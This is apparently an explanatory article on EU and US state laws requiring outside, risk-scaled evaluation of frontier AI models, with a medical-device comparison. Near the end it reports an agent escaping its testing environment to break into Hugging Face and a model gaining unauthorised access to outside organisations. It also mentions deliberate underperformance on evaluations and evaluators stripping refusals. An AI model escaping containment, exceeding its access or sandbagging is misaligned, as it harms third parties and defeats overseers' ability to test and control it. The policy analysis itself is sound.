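# Laws that require independent evaluation of AI models in proportion to risk

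## What a duty of outside evaluation is and how it can rise with risk

A duty of outside evaluation is a legal requirement that a company developing artificial intelligence (AI) let people who do not work for it examine its models or safety practices. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union and several US states have debated such duties for the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some are now law. The duties target rare but severe harms that could occur if a model helped someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or if its operators lost control of it. Many also reflect the idea that a more dangerous model should face more outside scrutiny.

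Developers already test their own models before release, but this leaves a company that has spent heavily on a model to decide whether it is safe to sell. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, gives this conflict of interest as one reason to bring in outsiders, and their wider range of expertise as another. A legal duty to test does not make testing easier, and the Center cautions that experts still find it very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to measure, and that they agree little on which risks matter most.

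### Testing, auditing and disclosing

In an independent evaluation, people outside the developer test or assess how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. An evaluator might ask a model for help with the steps of making a pathogen, judge how useful the answers would be to a novice, and then try to get past the model's refusals. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice published in July 2025, contains a duty to obtain such evaluations. The code is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to supplement their own testing with tests by qualified outsiders, unless the model is about as safe as one already on the market or they search early and find no qualified evaluator.

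In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a developer follows the law and its own safety framework. The framework is the developer's published set of rules for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. From January 1, 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the largest developers to retain each year "a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the part of the law on frameworks (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with the laws of California and New York and parts of the AI Act, which generally have developers assess and disclose their own risks.

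An auditor can do much of this work without querying the model. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for knowledge of biological weapons and to hold back any that scores above a set level. An auditor can check whether the company ran the test and acted on the result. Independent evaluators judge whether the test was good and the level sensible. A company could therefore pass its audit and release a dangerous model because its framework was lax, or fail with a harmless model because it broke its own strict rules.

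The weakest form of outside evaluation duty requires only disclosure. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. According to DLA Piper (2025), the report covers the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved." A developer that used no third-party evaluators can comply by saying so. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind listed in their laws.

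### Triggers

A trigger is the condition that brings a duty into force. The commonest in AI law is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Training consists of showing the model an enormous amount of text and other data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, a little at a time. A standard rule of thumb for language models puts the total at

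training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that learns from about 17 trillion tokens thus takes roughly 10^25 operations.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", its upper class of models. California and Illinois set a threshold ten times higher, calling a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations a frontier model. The EU's threshold for a general-purpose model of any sort is 10^23 operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

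A good AI chip of the early 2020s had a peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Running nonstop at that speed, one chip would need about 320 years to reach 10^25 operations and 3,200 years to reach 10^26. Ten thousand such chips, working together with no loss of speed, would pass 10^23 in under three hours, 10^25 in twelve days and 10^26 in about four months.

Compute is practical because a developer can work it out before training ends, so everyone knows early which rules apply. But it is only a rough measure of danger, and the experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter warned that hundreds of models might cross 10^25 within a few years.

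Revenue is another trigger. California and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. The law firm ZwillGen notes that California's law also applies some duties to all frontier developers. Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford to comply, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The California Legislature acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed.

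A law can also tie duties to capability, such as a test result showing that a model gives real help with a weapon. Capability is the closest measure of the danger, but someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the duty to test applies. Finally, an authority can designate a particular model or company. The AI Act lets the Commission do this, even for a model below the compute threshold.

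### How a duty can grow

Once a trigger has brought a duty into force, the duty can become heavier in several respects, and a law can change one while leaving the rest alone:

- Who is covered. A legislature can begin with a handful of companies and take in more as capable models spread. The drafters of the EU chapter worked on the assumption that 5 to 15 companies would fall under it.
- How often outsiders look. Illinois ties its audit to the calendar, once a year. The EU code ties its full risk assessment to events, above all the release of a model. With a yearly audit, a model can be in public use for months before an auditor looks at how the company handled it.
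- Depth of access, which means how much an evaluator may see. At the shallow end the evaluator sends ordinary queries, as any customer could. Deeper access takes in a version of the model without safeguards, internal documents, and the model weights (the trained parameters, which amount to the model itself). An evaluator who meets only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous ability or merely has a safeguard that an attacker might strip away. The European Commission's code provides, where appropriate, for access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and it suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.
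- Independence of the evaluator. The developer may choose and pay a private firm, or choose only among assessors that a government has approved, or face the regulator's own staff. Several US proposals use the middle option and call the approved assessor an independent verification organization, or IVO: a private assessor of AI models or developers that a government has designated or licensed.
- Publicity of the findings. A report may stay with the company, go to a regulator in confidence, or reach the public. Published versions usually allow for redaction, the removal of passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

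An earlier text of the bill before the Illinois General Assembly excluded sharing a model mainly for evaluation from its definition of "deploy", so a developer could give testers a model without that counting as a release. In Illinois, at least, shallow access is not due to a legal obstacle.

These changes can come in one step or several. In a law with a single step, developers below the threshold have no duty of outside evaluation, and all those above it have the same one. Under the Illinois law, for example, two companies that each earn more than $500 million must both undergo the same kind of audit once a year, even if one trained its largest model with just over 10^26 operations and the other used a hundred times as many. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the audit among the obligations that start a year after the rest of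 the law, but this delay does not depend on risk. A law can instead set several thresholds, each with its own duties, so that scrutiny keeps increasing after the first one.

### A working ladder: medical devices in the EU

European product-safety law has for decades required stricter assessment of riskier products, and medical devices are the clearest case. The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into four classes according to their intended purpose and inherent risks. The classification rules are based on the vulnerability of the human body and consider how a device enters the body and where it acts. Before selling a device, every manufacturer must assess whether it meets the safety requirements. For the higher classes, the manufacturer must also involve a notified body, an independent assessment organisation designated by a member state.

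The examples in the table come from a European Commission (2012) proposal, which described the same four classes under the older rules. The last column gives the usual route, but manufacturers can choose alternatives that rely more on testing the product.

| Class | Examples | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Sticking plasters, corrective glasses | None in ordinary cases; the manufacturer declares conformity itself |
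| IIa (low to medium) | Tracheal tubes, dental filling material | Notified body reviews the quality system and the technical file of one representative device per category |
| IIb (medium to high) | X-ray machines, bone plates and screws | As for IIa, but with one file per generic device group, a narrower grouping; every file for most implants |
| III (high) | Heart valves, hip replacements | Notified body reviews the quality system and the file of every device; an expert panel also examines the clinical assessment of new implants |

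Outside review increases with each class of device. The maker of a class I device, such as a plaster, draws up a technical file and signs a declaration, and a notified body is involved only for particular features, such as sterility or a measuring function. The notified body reviews a sample of files in class IIa, a larger share in class IIb, and every file in class III. For class III implants and certain class IIb devices that give or remove medicines, it must also send its assessment of the clinical evidence to an expert panel for review, and fully justify any departure from the panel's opinion.

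EU legislators explained in a recital to the regulation that manufacturers of class I devices, the lowest-risk class, should generally carry sole responsibility for assessing them "in view of the low level of vulnerability associated with such devices." The same reasoning supports outside review of higher-risk devices. Outside review takes money and the time of scarce specialists, and it does the most good where a hidden fault would cause a serious injury that a surgeon could not easily repair.

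The manufacturer picks its own notified body and may be tempted to look for a lenient one. The regulation therefore forbids applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and requires manufacturers to disclose earlier refusals and withdrawals. Notified bodies must be free of financial pressure and may demand any information they need. Their certificates last at most five years, and they can suspend or withdraw one sooner. The Commission may also move a device to a different risk class on new scientific evidence.

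The system has been expensive. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), so few notified bodies had been designated when the new rules took effect in 2021 that certification backed up, and the EU had to extend its transition deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028. Member states have since designated 51. The Commission now wants less outside review for classes IIa and IIb, in a package it expects to save more than €3 billion a year. The reforms were still proposals in September 2026, according to RAPS's *Convergence* (2026), a report from a conference of regulatory specialists. AI has a similar shortage of assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, says few organisations can yet assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

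A general-purpose AI model is also harder to assign to a risk class than a heart valve is. The valve has one intended purpose, which largely determines its class. The same AI model may draft letters for one user and search for software vulnerabilities for another, so its class depends on what it can do, which its developer may not fully know at release.

### Why danger cuts both ways

Evaluating an AI model can make it more dangerous, because a thorough evaluator needs much of what a thief would want: the version without safeguards, the weights, and a record of the prompts that drew out the worst answers. A law that requires deeper scrutiny of riskier models will therefore ask developers to share the most when a leak would do the most harm. But the case for having someone check the developer also grows with the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, considers outside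 assessment particularly valuable when a model approaches or reaches a worrying level of capability. Yet Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, which can make their findings less rigorous. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that ordinary queries are not enough to uncover a model's latent risks, and they look for ways to let outsiders examine its internals securely.

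## The EU AI Act of 2024: duties for the riskiest models and the regulator's power to test them

The EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted in June 2024, requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models and allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to test those models too. Outside evaluators usually see only as much of a model as its developer chooses to show them, but the AI Office has the legal power to demand more. The act does not expressly require developers to bring in outside evaluators.

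### Which models are in the upper class (Articles 51 and 52)

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under the act's definition, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, the risk must come from the models' "high-impact capabilities" and significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition covers much more than the catastrophic risks in the California and Illinois laws. Capabilities count as high-impact when they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as those models improve.

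Under Article 51, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, a model belongs to the class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Under a recital on these thresholds, the total includes the operations used for everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating artificial training data. A model that used 8 × 10^24 operations in its main training run and 3 × 10^24 in later fine-tuning would therefore exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25.

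Under Article 52 in the European Commission's edition, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. The notice may therefore be due well before the model exists.

In the same notice, the developer can argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk despite meeting the condition. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidance on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, explains that this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. Compute therefore creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which evidence about the model can overturn. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments without enough support and keep the model in the class.

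For models below the threshold, the Commission can use its power of designation on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific advisers. Annex XIII to the act lists the criteria:

- the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- its results on capability tests, its autonomy, and the tools it can use;
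- its reach, which the act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it;
- its number of registered end users.

A recital in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of these articles, calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, so no single one has to be met. The European Commission has noted that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A developer may ask for a designation to be reconsidered after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons.

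The Commission must adjust the compute threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. More efficient training methods, for example, can produce the same capabilities with fewer operations. The threshold in the July 2026 text was still the original 10^25 operations.

### What developers must do (Article 55)

Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave badly, and the developer must document it.
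- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- Protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 55 does not specify who should do the testing. Recital 114 comes closest. It calls for evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market, with adversarial testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing." Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties, and this one allows either internal or external testing. On the plain wording, a company could comply by having its own staff do all the testing, provided they did it well.

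Article 55 can also be read more strictly. It requires methods that reflect the state of the art, so if serious developers routinely use outside evaluators, a company that never does may struggle to show that its methods meet that standard. The AI Office leans toward this reading. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a workshop report published in October 2026, it called outside evaluators "a key element" of assessing and reducing systemic risks and cited the second of the four duties as the legal basis. No court has yet ruled on this reading.

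Until a European technical standard is available, a developer may rely on the Code of Practice to prove compliance. The code makes outside evaluation the default. Developers who use neither the code nor a standard must show that they have "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The European Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that most of the relevant developers have signed the code. The act's confidentiality rules cover anything developers hand over under Article 55, including trade secrets.

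### How the AI Office can test a model itself (Articles 90 to 92)

The AI Office can initiate an independent evaluation itself, and may do so after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Under Article 90, the panel may send a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, but it does not oblige the Commission to act.

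The Commission can also request the records that developers must keep under the act and any other information needed to assess compliance, under Article 91, which is reproduced in Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024). The AI Office can thus study a company's own test results before deciding whether to run tests itself. The panel may ask the Commission to request documents on its behalf.

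Article 92 then allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Office may evaluate the model to check compliance if the documents were not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. It can use its own staff or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access through an application programming interface (API, which lets software send queries to a model) or other technical means, "including source code". Before demanding access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards.

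Article 92 does not mention model weights or versions without safeguards. The Commission filled in much of the detail in July 2026, in rules on how it conducts evaluations. Under European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access must suit the purpose of the evaluation and may include:

- the model weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
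- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while evaluators interact with it;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The developer may not impose technical or other limits that materially hinder a proper evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off any logging of what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a company could read the evaluators' prompts, learn what they were looking for, and train its next model to do well on the same questions.

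An evaluator who has the weights can remove a model's refusals by training it further. Employee-level access might also include internal versions that the public never sees.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, the same regulation requires it to consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. A past contract does not automatically exclude an expert, which may matter because many of the best evaluators have worked for the leading companies. Experts must declare their interests and maintain security protocols. The developer may submit reasoned objections to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission can recruit through an open call, keep a standing list, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly.

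The draft rules drew mixed reactions in spring 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* welcomed them as a source of "much-needed legal certainty". The *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, objected that companies might get as little as 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. The final regulation gives them at least 21 days.

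The AI Office can choose whether to use any of these powers. Unlike the notified body for a class III medical device, it has no duty to test any particular model, before or after release. Article 55, like the Illinois law, imposes the same duties however far a model exceeds the threshold. A more dangerous model will get more scrutiny from the regulator only if the AI Office decides to give it more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a legal analysis, doubts that the office has enough staff to fully use its powers.

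### Orders and fines (Articles 93 and 101)

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Article 93 of the act, archived by AGORA as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make these binding. A recall would have little effect on a model whose weights are free to download, since copies would remain on other people's computers.

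In urgent cases, the July 2026 regulation lets the Commission block a model from the market as an interim measure, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the act protects, but the Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the company has broken the law. This is the closest the EU rules come to a power to stop a release, though the Commission would have to know of the danger in time.

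Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for refusing access for an evaluation, or for giving incorrect or misleading information, without first proving that its model is unsafe. When setting the fine, it must consider how serious the offence was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

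The Commission has five years from the offence to impose a fine. A request for documents or model access restarts this period, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

### When the rules began, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

Legislators gave developers a year to comply before the Commission could punish them.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 1, 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
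| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| August 10, 2026 | The detailed rules on evaluations |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2, 2025 |

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 27, 2026, did not change the main parts of this system. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to the articles on classification, evaluations by the AI Office or fines. According to Lawfare, the package's delays do not affect the AI Office's powers to request information, evaluate models and order corrective measures.

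The delays apply to a separate class, high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, for example in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure, or as a safety component of a regulated product. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the rules for most of the listed uses now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on August 2, 2028.

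Most high-risk systems in the listed areas need no outside assessment before sale. Under Article 43 of the 2024 text, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, checks its own quality management and technical documents and declares that the system complies. Outside assessors called notified bodies assess some biometric systems, mainly those whose developers have not fully applied official standards, and products such as medical devices whose own laws already require a notified body. Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models. The only outsiders the act itself empowers to test those models are the AI Office and any experts it appoints.

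### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", in which developers supplied information and discussed how to improve their practices. The Commission still prefers these dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

The AI Office first used those powers on August 24, 2026, when it sent some developers formal requests for information. Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and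 what they do with outside safety recommendations. The Commission also asked about security against theft and how developers monitor the use of their models. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said that some developers had received no request because they were already in close contact with the Commission. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

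These questions suggest that the AI Office treats outside evaluation as part of compliance, even though Article 55 does not mention it. The answers are not public, so we cannot yet tell whether the questions have led any developer to give evaluators more access.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded on September 11 that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating both companies. Constantin (2026),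 recounting the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, writes that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers what happened. It exempts research, testing and development on a model before the model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this leaves the Commission without authority over incidents during testing. But Article 55 expressly lists development as a source of the systemic risks that developers must assess and reduce. If the exemption is broad, the AI Office may have to wait for a release before it can demand access to evaluate a model, even if the model has already caused harm outside the company that built it.

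Up to early December 2026, the Commission's publicly reported steps were all requests for information, and it had not announced a fine or an evaluation under Article 92. But it has been preparing to commission and judge evaluations. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of AI agents. In July 2026 the AI Office showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring outside evaluators on their skills and their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Feedback was mostly positive, though some experts asked for clearer criteria on financial and managerial independence. The AI Office says its views may still change.

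## The EU Code of Practice of 2025: outside evaluation as the default

Most of the leading developers have signed the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which commits them to more outside evaluation than Article 55 of the AI Act expressly requires. The value of this commitment depends on how easily they can use its two exemptions. One is for models about as safe as an earlier model, and the other is for developers who look for an evaluator but fail to find one.

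### A voluntary code with legal weight

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, and three weeks later issued an opinion that it meets the requirements of Article 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025).

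Signing the code is voluntary but has advantages. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, the European Commission promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the code.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states among the code's objectives that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could therefore decide that a developer had followed the code and still broken Article 55. CSET overstates the benefit of following the code when it describes it as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a developer who follows the code complies with the act.

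A signatory that skips a promised outside evaluation has broken a voluntary commitment, which is not in itself an offence. To fine the company, the Commission would have to show that it had breached the act, for instance because its testing fell short of the state of the art.

### Who signed and who refused

As of September 2026, 21 companies had accepted the whole code, according to the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. The Safety and Security chapter matters only to the few that build models with systemic risk.

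Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). The company must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign the code. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) also reports that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to join. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also missing from the list of initial signatories. Article 55 still applies to any of these companies that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU, but they have not promised to use outside evaluators.

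### How the duty changed from draft to draft

The experts published three drafts before the final text, and the duty to use outside evaluators changed each time.

| Version | Outside testing before release | Outside testing after release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 14, 2024 | "Sufficient" independent testing, with no listed exemptions | "Meaningful" independent testing, as appropriate |
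| Second draft, December 19, 2024 | Only for risks where the developer cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | Protected access for outside assessors, with suggested deadlines |
| Third draft, March 11, 2025 | For every systemic risk the developer identifies, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or safely derived from one; best efforts to find an assessor | A research programme with free credits for using the model |
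| Final text, July 10, 2025 | For every systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe or a search finds no qualified evaluator | Free access for an "adequate number" of evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe |

Under Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), developers would have sorted dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity and opened their models to independent experts, "especially for high severity tiers", where outsiders would also have checked the developer's key test results. Much was still undecided, and Oliver, Peukert and colleagues asked readers who should count as an appropriate evaluator, when outside assessment was unnecessary, and how to adapt the depth of access and the time for testing to the size of the risk. They also suggested that a developer could do less when a new model had the same capabilities as models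 already in safe use, an idea that later grew into the exemption for similarly safe models.

Developers objected that there were too few capable evaluators, that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might turn into "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which no model could be released without an outsider's consent. Other participants wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* largely sided with the developers. It required outside assessment only if a model might add to the risks already on the market or if the company's own staff lacked the knowledge to judge it. The experts also stressed that developers could disagree with an assessor's recommendations, as long as they recorded the disagreement in their report on the model.

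The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reversed this by making outside assessment the default for every systemic risk, so a developer now needed a reason to avoid it. Because of continuing worry about a shortage of evaluators, the experts delayed the duty until November 2025. They also confirmed that a developer could reject an evaluator who would not protect its trade secrets, even if this left it with no evaluator.

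Industry groups called the outside assessments "burdensome", according to *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May. Civil society groups disagreed about whether the third draft was an advance. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, thought the safeguards as a whole were much weaker than in the first draft, but welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a statement by the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes "a retreat from default third‑party evaluation". The third draft did make exemption harder than the second, as the Ada Lovelace Institute says, but WITNESS has a better case if the comparison is with the first draft, which contained no exemptions. However, the first draft's duty to arrange "sufficient" testing "as appropriate" would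 have been hard to enforce.

During the last round of drafting, the think tank interface proposed a stricter rule under which developers would always need an outside assessor unless a four-week search found none. The final code gives four weeks as an example of how long to search, up from two in the third draft, but it keeps the exemption for similarly safe models. It also drops the delay until November 2025.

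Two other late changes favoured developers. The third draft would have had outsiders carry out risk assessments, which include model evaluations, but the final text has them carry out only the evaluations. An outsider may test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, but the developer alone estimates how likely an attack is and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The experts also relaxed the definition of a similarly safe model. The third draft required such a model to score no higher than the earlier model on relevant tests and to have no additional capabilities. The final text lets developers disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

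### When developers must use outside evaluators (Appendix 3.5)

The final duty, in Appendix 3.5 of the text that the European Commission published, applies to each systemic risk separately. Every signatory must consider four risks:

- that the model helps someone carry out a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack;
- that people lose the ability to direct or shut down the model;
- that the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks;
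- that it enables the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The developer must add any other systemic risks it identifies, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. A model may need outside evaluation for one risk and be exempt for another.

Outside evaluation is part of the full risk assessment that a developer must complete before release. The developer must repeat the assessment if something seriously undermines its reasons for considering the model acceptable, such as a serious incident or a jump in capability after further training. It must also reassess each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe for every risk. The developer need not redo parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid, so a repeat assessment does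 not always involve outside evaluators.

To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models, and proper information security. They must agree to protect any confidential business information they need to see. They must also be independent, which the code defines as not depending on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and being free from its control in reaching conclusions. The developer still chooses them. The second and third drafts mentioned assessors recognised by the AI Office, but the final text does not.

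### What makes a model "similarly safe"

To use this exemption, a developer needs an earlier model for comparison, which the code calls a safe reference model. That model must either have gone through the code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, or have been on the market before July 10, 2025. In either case, the developer must know the model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The code assumes that developers know their own models well enough. To use a competitor's model, a company would need everything required for a full assessment, including the weights, so in practice companies can mostly use only their own models and some open ones.

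The new model must then pass three tests for the risk in question:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
- The new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks, both of general capability and of capabilities specific to the risk, apart from a negligible margin of error and harmless minor increases.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk materially.

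The developer must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in these comparisons. If the reference model later stops qualifying, for example because an incident shows it to be more dangerous than previously thought, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete all the steps it skipped.

### One new model, two exemptions

Suppose a company has released model A after a full assessment and now wants to release model B, which it has trained further on computer code. Both models score 80 on a general benchmark. A scores 55 and B scores 54 on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons. A scores 40 and B scores 58 on a set of hacking tasks.

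The company finds no new way in which B could help a bioterrorist, and B has the same safeguards as A. B is therefore similarly safe with respect to biological risk, and the company can rely on its own tests for that risk. But the rise from 40 to 58 is not minor, so the company must look for outside evaluators for the risk of cyberattacks.

The company opens a public call for 20 business days, well before the planned release, and promptly contacts the evaluators it identifies. Two organisations reply. One does not qualify because it has no secure systems for handling an unprotected model. The other qualifies but is fully booked until after the release. The company may then go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the cyber risk is acceptable. If B was already close to the company's limit, the uncertainty could be a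 reason to strengthen B's safeguards or delay its release. The code does not specify how much weight to give the uncertainty.

If the company had started looking for outside evaluators a week before release, it could not have relied on the failed search, because the code requires an early one. If B had been a new flagship model that scored 90 on the general benchmark, the company would have had trouble claiming the similarity exemption for any risk, including biological weapons. The comparison covers general capability as well as the specific danger, so a model that is much more capable overall will usually need outside evaluation for every risk.

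The company makes these judgements itself and has to justify them in its report to the AI Office. The report is due only when the model goes on the market, and sometimes up to 15 business days later, so the AI Office can usually dispute the company's reasoning only after people have started using the model.

### Access, time and resources for evaluators

Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of support as the developer's own testing teams. The developer must give them enough time, computing power and engineering help so that a software bug or a stray refusal does not make the model look less capable than it is. Where appropriate, they should also see past test results, relevant training data and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins). The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' queries or the model's answers without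 permission.

Access to the model can go well beyond ordinary queries. Besides the version with the fewest safeguards, the code lists several kinds of internal information that an evaluator may need:

- activations, the numbers inside the model while it processes a query;
- gradients, which show how small changes to the model's parameters or input would alter its output;
- logits, the raw scores from which the model picks its next word;
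- chains of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer.

A model's chain of thought can help an evaluator judge whether a poor score reflects the model's real ability, because it might show that the model deliberately underperformed on a dangerous task even if its answer does not. The code requires evaluations to reduce the chance of such deception and to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could.

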